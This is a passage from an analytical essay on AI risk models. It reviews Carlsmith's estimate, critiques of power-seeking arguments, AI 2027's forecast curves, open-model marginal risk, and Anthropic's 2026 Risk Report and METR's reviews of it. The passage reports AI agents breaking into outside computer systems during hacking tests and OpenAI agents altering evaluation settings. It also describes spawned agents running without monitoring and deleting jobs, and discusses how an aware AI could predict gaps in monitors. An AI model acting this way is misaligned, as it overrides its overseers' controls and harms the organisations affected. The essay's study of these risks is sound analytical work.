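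In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but raising only the third and fifth from 40% to 57% would be enough to pass 10%. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth, because a world that lets AI do a trillion dollars of damage is also more likely to lose control altogether. If he did revise it, he changed one of the model's numbers in response to an objection to its structure.

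The conclusions are weak evidence of anyone's motives. Carlsmith's employer funded work on AI risk and would have been better served by a high estimate, but he chose a format that Soares thought made the estimate too low. Soares ran an institute that warned of a high risk, and he preferred a format that gives a higher estimate. Carlsmith warned readers that he and most people he discussed AI risk with were heavily selected for being worried about it. He also reported that low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and that his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

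### A hidden step in the argument

Critics who think such models exaggerate the risk often question the content of a premise. David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. The podcast Bio(un)ethical (*David Thorstad*) also introduces him as an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that took risks to humanity's long-term future seriously. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the support for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI and that some unsafe AI will seek power.

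Both premises draw on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this but separates it from two stronger claims, that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that power is useful to an AI therefore doesn't show that the AI would sacrifice humanity to get it.

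In risk-model terms, Thorstad has found several steps combined into one. Carlsmith himself warned that stating an argument in few premises can hide how much it requires, so the two agree on that danger, though not on this case. But adding Thorstad's steps to the list and multiplying again could count the same doubt twice, because Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise already allows for AI systems that seek some power without disempowering everyone. Thorstad also restates the six premises as unconditional claims. This does not affect his paper, which multiplies no probabilities, but a reader who assigned probabilities to his version could not simply multiply them.

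Thorstad also challenges a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count the ways an agent might value the outcomes open to it. Shutdown leads to a single outcome, while staying on leads to many, so most ways of assigning values favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. With enough of these states, the same method of counting implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that those states are equivalent, the original count is weak evidence about shutdown too. The result therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes.

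Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no for sensible moral reasons. That counts against the fear that an AI would take such an instruction too literally, but an answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an AI would do when given a difficult task and the means to carry it out. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to detect an AI's undesirable goals. He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the claim they need. This doesn't show that the claim is false, and he offers no probability to compare with Carlsmith's.

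### The growth curve in AI 2027

A forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability depends heavily on the equation used to extrapolate past progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. It is mainly a story about how AI might rapidly become superhuman, and a separate timelines model supports its dates. Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's work, co-wrote AI 2027.

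The model uses "time horizons", which measure AI ability by how long a task would take a skilled person. If an AI can reliably do tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is one hour. Forecasters can then estimate when the horizon will be long enough for an AI to replace the best programmers. Under exponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time, but AI 2027 allowed for faster "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

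Suppose the horizon is now one hour and the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That total stays below 60 months however large n is.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from one hour | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 11 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
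| 2 million hours | 21 | 10.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 billion hours | 31 | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |
| Unlimited | No limit | Never | 5 years |

A thousandfold disagreement about the time horizon an AI needs to replace a programmer would move the date by five years on the exponential curve and by about one year on the accelerating curve. The choice of curve therefore determines much of the forecast before anyone debates what AI has to be able to do. The length of the first doubling also matters, because a first doubling of twelve months would double the time to every date in the last column.

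titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected to the model at length. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, is a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI and worked through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring response, much of the critique concerns the accelerating curve and the lack of justification for it. The response's own author had already found the curve suspicious while trying out the code, and had set its probability to about zero. Readers could make that change themselves because the AI Futures Project had published the code, whereas the users of JPMorgan's loss estimate could not open the bank's spreadsheet.

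The forecast's authors took the criticism seriously. Lifland checked titotal's essay for errors before it appeared, and he had released an updated model on June 8, 2025, eleven days before the essay came out. titotal judged that the update dealt with some objections but left most of them standing. The authors accepted that their model was imperfect but considered it the least bad one available. They argued that publishing it showed readers where their dates came from and gave critics something to improve. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to existing data before anyone based decisions on such a model. A third writer, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that much of the dispute was about how closely each part of a model should match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

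Past data can't easily distinguish the two curves. In the example above, twenty months of progress would lengthen the horizon from one hour to about 10 hours on the exponential curve and 14 on the accelerating one. Errors in measuring horizons could easily hide that difference, but the two curves imply very different dates for later milestones.

The same problem limits any verdict on AI 2027 at the end of 2026, twenty months after it appeared. The story's central date, when AI overtakes the best human programmers, is in early 2027. AI has advanced very quickly since publication, which fits the scenario's general forecast and counts against forecasts of slow progress. But this doesn't show that the scenario's equation was right, since a steady exponential with a short doubling time would also have produced fast progress.

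AI progress could accelerate, for example because AI systems increasingly help with AI research, even though an accelerating curve also suits people who want governments to act soon. The forecast could come true for that reason even if titotal's objections to how the model represented acceleration are correct. It could also fail because of a bad input or a delay that no curve would have predicted.

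### What to compare an open model with

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. They can't take the model back afterwards. People who want to restrict such releases tend to point to everything a malicious user could do with the model, while those who want to allow them often focus on its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what such a user could already do.

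*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the risk that open models add. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford led the work, with co-authors from organisations that release open models, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

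Kapoor and colleagues found that the method explained why the marginal risk was low in some cases. In general, though, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This conclusion was less convenient for supporters of open release than a finding of low risk in every area would have been. They also found that some earlier studies disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions.

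A risk model can compare a new open model with older technologies, such as a search engine, or with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, 2% with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to bypass and 2.2% with the open model. The open model adds 1.2 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 0.2 compared with the closed model. A campaigner could quote the full 2.2% and a developer the 0.2 points, and both figures would be correct.

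The full risk figure for a model can mislead by including harm that would happen without the model. If a chatbot only repeats what is in a library book, banning the chatbot wouldn't remove the danger. Supporters of the marginal approach, which counts only the harm a release adds, can fairly respond to most objections by saying that a regulator deciding on one release can prevent only that added harm.

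That reply works less well for a long series of releases. If 20 models are released one after another and each raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total risk ends up 2.65 times as high as at the start. Small risks add up in the same way when reactor analysts drop hundreds of pathways because each is small. Developers can also use one another's models as the baseline, as some company risk reports do, so that each release makes the next easier to justify.

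A regulator could reveal the accumulated risk by comparing every release with the tools available on a fixed date. But this would hold the twentieth developer responsible for risk added by the previous nineteen, so it would suit a limit on the whole series better than a decision about one model. An analyst using the method of Kapoor and colleagues can report both the change in risk and its level, since the second step already requires an estimate of the existing risk. The accumulated risk goes unreported only if the analyst publishes the change without the level.

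A model can also become more dangerous after its marginal risk has been assessed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps marginal risk as a guide and says that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and widely available. But it warns that a comparison made on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards, which further training can weaken. The framework therefore calls for predefined conditions that trigger a new evaluation, and for outside audits and continuous monitoring of open models more capable than the best closed ones.

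## AI risk models built by developers

The companies that build advanced AI also publish models of its risks. They have a more direct stake than most campaigners, since a high estimate could delay a product or stop their own staff from using it. They also hold most of the evidence. The August 2026 edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, explains the company's reasoning over 186 pages. It covers three catastrophic risks: misaligned AI that does serious harm of its own accord, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

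Anthropic published the report on August 14 and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers AI models that existed on July 15. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily but the company doesn't plan to release.

### A sum with three terms

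Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned AI computations, after subtracting whatever harm people prevent. It then divides the total into three parts:

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The first term covers harm through eight pathways that Anthropic names. Broadly, an AI model could undermine safety research, tamper with code or training data, escape its developer's control, or interfere with other AI companies and governments. The second term covers harm through any other pathway. The third covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose, such as by planting a hidden flaw during training.

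Anthropic divides the first term again, into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is a product of three factors:

risk = P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic has seen examples of known misalignment, so the first factor is high, and the company argues instead that the harm is small and that staff would probably prevent most of it. For unknown misalignment that affects many situations, it argues mainly that the first factor is very low. In a long review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities. He agrees that they are true but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them.

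As part of its case for the last factor, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen in monitored settings, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. One of Anthropic's monitors samples a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that the company's AI models take in common coding tools. If that monitor worked alone and sampled at random, it would fail to sample any of ten attempts only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If the AI made all ten attempts in unmonitored settings, it would sample none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

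Much of the report's argument also depends on a single assumption, Claim 1, which holds that current AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the methods people use to check them. If that is wrong, the lack of evidence for hidden misalignment is much less reassuring and the monitors work less well, so two of the three factors rise together.

Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and people fail to prevent 10% of the harm, and that if it is false, these figures are 20% and 100%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.1% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. An analyst who is 95% sure of Claim 1 should use the weighted average, about 1.1%, which is eleven times the figure for when the claim is true. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities as a limitation of its argument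 and accepts that several other claims would also fail if Claim 1 did.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Based on its claims, Anthropic rates the covered risk, which comes from the eight pathways, as very low. It rates both the unlisted risk and the engineered risk as low. If these ratings use the same scale, most of the risk it estimates comes from outside the eight pathways. Yet the claims about those pathways take up about 36 pages, compared with little more than two for the unlisted and engineered risks.

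Anthropic addresses unlisted pathways in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It says that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that its list of eight pathways covers the possibilities it could identify. For each pathway, it believes that the harm is unlikely or that staff would detect and stop it. This shows that Anthropic looked for other pathways, but the result depends on how well the people who looked could imagine them. Students and mechanics who looked at a fault tree for a car with branches removed from the tree thought it was more complete than it was.

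Mowshowitz accepts the eight pathways as a plausible list of things that could go wrong, but not as grounds for ruling out others. He compares the problem to testing an AI on questions it has already seen. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, success against those eight is weak evidence that the safeguards would handle a ninth.

Even then, eight is a small sample. Someone who drew eight pathways at random and found them all safe could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 31% of all possible pathways were dangerous, because 0.69⁸ is about 5%. Anthropic could reply that it deliberately picked the most serious pathways. That is a good reply if the unlisted pathways are milder versions of the listed ones, but not if some are of a different kind, such as an AI that harms outsiders while trying to finish a routine task.

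The list of pathways has changed little, although the AI models have changed a great deal. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. That report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and used nine pathways, which the summary of Bowman's talk calls "representative". By early 2026 there were eight, and the August report kept essentially the same ones. A representative list can provide examples for testing safeguards, but the claim that it is sufficient is stronger and needs a separate argument.

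To Anthropic's credit, its equation includes a term for unlisted scenarios. Anthropic states in a numbered claim that its conclusion depends on the list being good enough, so a critic like Mowshowitz can reject that claim without working through the rest. Readers of the Reactor Safety Study or the assessments of Boeing's 737 MAX had to discover for themselves that something was missing. Anthropic's term is similar to the extra row for "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, although Anthropic describes it with a word instead of a frequency.

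### What Anthropic left out of its threat models

The misalignment section excludes harm from what Anthropic calls honest mistakes, such as an AI writing careless code. Mowshowitz objects that incompetence often causes serious trouble. He cites an example from Nate Soares in which an AI carelessly creates other AI agents, one of which is misaligned. Because the misaligned agent does the harm but exists through the first AI's ordinary error, it is unclear how much of the risk to count in the total.

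The report itself describes a milder case. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. These agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, and were caught only afterward. If the deletion was accidental, it falls outside the misalignment risk, even though the same gap in monitoring could have let a misaligned agent do more harm.

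Mowshowitz goes too far when he describes the threat model as focused on intentional harm. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview excluded honest mistakes and misuse by people, but it counted unintended side effects of misaligned actions. The August definitions, as he summarises them, also count harm "whether or not the harm is intended". The exclusion covers harm from AI computations that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unobjectionable. That is narrower than excluding all accidents, but someone still has to decide which accidents qualify.

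He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not one of the core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack is unlikely to be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with the risk. The argument also covers each pathway only in isolation, but a break-in that does modest damage could give an AI or a criminal the access needed for something much worse.

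His third objection concerns biological weapons. Anthropic changed its threshold for treating an AI model as dangerously helpful in developing new ones, and the revised version covers only whether AI can replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks that is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways AI could help. The change could lower the assessed risk without altering any test result, because other kinds of help no longer count towards the threshold.

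The same part of the report contains a chain of required stages like those in AI risk models built by advocates. Anthropic gives each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a weapon far worse than Covid-19. It gives each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is ten times as high at both ends, which matches ten attackers making one attempt each.

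Mowshowitz asks how many attackers there are and how many attempts each could make. Both questions concern the structure of the estimate, since twenty attackers instead of ten, or two attempts each instead of one, would roughly double the risk even if every percentage stayed the same. He also thinks several of the percentages are too low, and points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. Anthropic used the top of its range, which it described as on the high side, but Mowshowitz replies that when a threat model is this uncertain, even the top of its range may be too low.

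Anthropic also assumes that its classifiers block dangerous biological questions. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on some of the conversations in which contractors rated Claude's answers, because someone had marked that traffic as internal. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without them. A better estimate of how many dangerous questions the classifiers catch would not have revealed this gap. Anthropic worried mainly that it might have made other, similar mistakes.

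### The break-ins of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission in three cases. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. All four happened while Claude was taking hacking tests built by one outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude was told in the tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

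In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the AI went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the attack surprised OpenAI's officials, and that the company said it would slow its development of AI models while it overhauled its systems.

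None of the eight pathways clearly covers a break-in at an ordinary company. One covers interference with research at other well-funded AI developers, but the incidents Anthropic reported were not attacks of that kind. The OpenAI case fits the list better in one respect, because OpenAI says some of its agents also changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers. Agents that tamper with the tests researchers rely on may undermine safety research, which is on Anthropic's list, even if they do it only to get a better score. Mowshowitz describes most of what happened at OpenAI as incidental harm, including damage to the training process.

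This doesn't prove that the list omits a large risk, because Anthropic meant it to cover catastrophes and none of the incidents was one. They are more like the near misses that Lewis's group looked for in reactor records. But an AI that breaks into outside systems to complete a test shows a tendency that could do more harm if the AI were more capable or in a more dangerous setting. It would be harder to defend a later report that still had no pathway for this.

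Even the frequency of such events depends on which runs the analyst counts. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. In the UK tests, the rate was about one in five, nearly 10,000 times higher. Neither rate is wrong, because Claude may not have reached the internet in most of Anthropic's runs, and the two groups of incidents are not equally serious.

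The search also left out a set of tests that had internet access, and so missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as bad. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had noticed none of the original incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. That weakens the claim that monitors would catch at least one of several attempts by a misaligned AI, though Anthropic's monitoring of everyday internal use differs from its checks on an outside partner's tests.

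According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic gave the incidents as the reason for raising its risk rating to low. Anthropic didn't add a pathway, and its claims about the listed pathways still implied a very low risk. It moved the overall rating up one step because it had become less certain. That is a sensible response to a surprise, but it doesn't identify which part of the risk model was wrong.

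Mowshowitz thinks the rating couldn't have been lower than "low", because Anthropic already rated the engineered part "low" and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic suggested that its arguments probably still supported "very low". These positions are hard to reconcile if "low" and "very low" have fixed meanings, which Mowshowitz doubts.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, which used the same eight pathways. METR agreed that low risk on all eight indicated a low risk of sabotage overall, and found the reasoning for this sufficient. This is the strongest outside support for the list of pathways. METR sells no AI products, but it depends on developers for access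 to their systems.

METR asked Anthropic to state that its conclusion also relied on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. If one was, Claude would have better opportunities to sabotage that company's research, and Anthropic's argument that this pathway posed little risk would be substantially weaker. The analysts had considered the pathway, but the risk looked small because they took this condition for granted, just as Boeing's engineers had with pilots' reactions. The condition may not last, since Mowshowitz's account of the August report describes other developers using Claude to advance their own AI work.

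The three later reviews in the table below differ in how much METR saw and how much it could publish. The October review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The two from November are METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

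| Review | What METR saw | Redactions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Full report and answers to over two dozen questions | Five in the public report, with little influence on METR's view | Risk very low but not negligible |
| October, misalignment section | The internal report only | None in the review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it | Risk probably low |
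| November, automated research section | Private report and extensive internal data | Important redactions described in the review | Risk low, but the warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| November, speed of AI research | Extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress about twice as fast as in an earlier period |

In October METR agreed with the low rating mainly because the AI models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's reason for agreeing matters for the unlisted pathways because an AI too weak to carry out a complicated plan is safer on every pathway, including those nobody has thought of. A safeguard usually protects against particular kinds of harm, so its value depends on whether the list of pathways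 is complete.

That protection disappears as the AI improves, and the evidence for it was already thin in March, when METR found that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is too short to rule out rare disasters, just as a few hundred reactor-years of operation were too short to rule out rare nuclear accidents.

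The November dispute was about a threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing the research. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

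The answer also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace before AI began to speed up research. METR estimated that progress had become about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI had already made research 10% faster in that period, the new pace would be 2.2 times the original. If AI caused only 80% of the total increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.96 times the original, just below the threshold. An analyst could therefore use the same measurements to report that the threshold had or had not been crossed.

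Anthropic also measures whether AI could replace its researchers by asking AI models to find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 solved 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate that an AI could fully replace its researchers. The test leaves out problems that an older model could solve reliably. If those made up 40% of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, its score on the full set would be about 78%. Leaving them out is fair if Anthropic chose the 85% threshold for the shorter list, but the score doesn't measure the share of researchers' work that AI can do.

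In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future AI models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic said it redacted the November assessment to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That would be a real harm, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers can't check how the withheld evidence supports those conclusions. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

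### Which risks other developers track

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks it tracks and the safeguards they require. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria. It must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

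Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met the criteria. Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023, did not meet them, and the company moved it to other policies, including its usage rules and its investigations of influence campaigns. The seemingly neutral requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable makes persuasion less likely to qualify, since its effects on an election or on public trust may build up slowly. The requirement that harms be measurable leaves out those that are hard to measure, as does the NRC's treatment of sabotage at fuel pools.

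OpenAI may have had an interest in dropping persuasion as a risk category. It was the only category in which the company had rated its GPT-4o model above low, and under the old rules a "high" rating would have blocked a release. But the rating was only borderline medium, well below "high". The written criteria also count in OpenAI's favour, although the company published them only after rating GPT-4o.

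Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It also expanded its approach to AI that might resist being directed or shut down. The table compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks with the threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Core threat model | Tracked | Tracked |
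| Cyberattacks | Not a core threat model | Tracked | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Core threat model | Tracked | Tracked |
| Misaligned AI | Core threat model | Under research | Added in 2025 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not a core threat model | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

All three companies gain from releasing AI models quickly, so a shared incentive to keep risk estimates low doesn't explain why their lists differ. Each might still leave out the risk that would restrict it most, but three companies are too few to test that idea. At least one listed risk has led a company to limit its own work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking that crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

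Companies can also fall short in how they search for risks. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic search for unknown risks. A low score weakens an argument like Claim 7, which depends on a thorough search, but it doesn't show that a company missed any particular danger, because a framework is a set of promises.

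Developers' risk models may omit misalignment that spreads among AI agents after release, for instance when they influence one another. According to PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread*, a summary of an outside analysis, many risk reports neglect this, although Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discusses it. Even if each agent passes its tests before release, those tests could miss how misalignment later spreads.

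Independent assessors also leave out some risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that study, describes indirect undermining of human control as explicitly out of scope and calls it an important risk that nobody has yet measured. METR had no product whose release depended on the answer, and a one-month pilot study of four companies could not cover every risk.

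### Signs of interest and of honest prioritising

Several features of Anthropic's report are hard to explain if the company was trying to produce a low estimate. It disclosed embarrassing failures that it could have kept private, including the missing biological filters and repeated training on material it had meant to exclude. It raised its risk rating about two weeks after disclosing the first break-ins, although the report formally covered only the period up to July 15. It described both the whole risk and its marginal risk. Mowshowitz, who rejects much of the argument, says he had been sceptical of the reports but now thinks he was wrong.

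Anthropic's choice of eight pathways also looks more like honest prioritising than deliberate omission. Anthropic had settled on them before the July incidents, METR accepted them, and no published document shows anybody removing a pathway because it made the risk look too high. Readers can conclude little from the reduction from nine to eight without knowing the reason for it. The list may still be too short, and nobody outside the company can rule out that Anthropic unconsciously favoured a short one.

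Anthropic's handling of its thresholds is better evidence of self-interest. The company revised its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons, which it would itself have to act on. Experience can justify such changes, and Mowshowitz doesn't object to the new wording on research. But he expects AI companies to find a way around any threshold that an apparently harmless model crosses, and also to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He wants them to honour thresholds even when that seems pointless, because the purpose was to agree on the response in advance.

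The difference between the public and private statements about the speed of research is more telling, because Anthropic knew about the uncertainty when it published the firmer version. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was not simply false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and some of the missing detail may have been commercially sensitive. But adding that the true figure might exceed two would have revealed little to competitors, and it would have told readers that the warning threshold might already have been crossed.

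Anthropic also described the break-ins differently to different audiences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, including one about a letter from the company to Congress. The letter said the incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration error, not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

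The choice between those explanations determines where the incidents belong in the risk model. If Claude broke into real systems only because it believed they were simulated, its actions could count as honest mistakes, which the misalignment term excludes. If it noticed signs that the systems were real but explained them away, the same break-ins are evidence of misalignment and should raise the estimate. In the UK tests, the internet access was deliberate, so a configuration error can't explain what Claude did there.

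## Checks on a model's structure

None of Anthropic's eight pathways clearly covered an AI that broke into strangers' computers to finish a test. Engineers in older industries have had similar surprises. They now search for hazards by fixed procedures and require analysts to justify any hazard they leave out. In some industries, a regulator chooses the most important scenarios itself.

### Searching for hazards by procedure

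Chemical engineers developed HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in the early 1960s. A team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words, such as "more", "less", "early" and "late", to what each part is meant to do. For a cooling-water pipe, "less" prompts the team to ask what could reduce the flow and what would happen next. Because the team examines every part, it depends less on someone remembering a past accident.

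STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, is a newer method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of the people, software and machines that control the system. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if it is not given, is given wrongly or at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

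In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) applied the method to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. In one scenario, an operator follows the wrong procedure and connects the pump to an already empty emergency tank, so no water reaches the fuel even though no component has failed.

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that older tools miss many such accidents because they are designed to find things that break, whereas software usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares HAZOP and STPA on a design for driverless container carriers that would share port roads with trucks and pedestrians. Separate teams applied the two methods and found mostly similar scenarios.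 But HAZOP is designed to find departures from the intended design, so it did not help where that design was itself dangerous.

Another comparison shows how much a single method can miss. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. FMEA, an analysis of how each component could fail, found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Together they found 30 distinct hazards. By the published matching of the two lists, STPA missed eight of these and FMEA missed eleven, seven of which were rated catastrophic in the STPA analysis.

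At Loviisa, STPA found all 40 component failures and four operator errors that were already in the plant's risk model. The STPA analysis described the operator errors in more detail, but Koivisto thought this detail was little benefit for the extra time. The system was simple and the plant's analysts had already studied it with several methods, so there may have been little left to find. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 59 NRC staff. Participants used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral judge of the method.

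An interested party can limit what either method finds by choosing what to apply it to. A HAZOP team picks its guide words and the system's boundaries before it starts. STPA analysts can define the losses however they like. Koivisto, for example, counted only melted fuel, because the plant's Level 1 study stops there. A company that defined its losses as harm from a misaligned AI could search thoroughly without considering harm from an AI's honest mistakes. STPA also doesn't rank the scenarios it produces, so someone still has to decide which ones go into the risk model.

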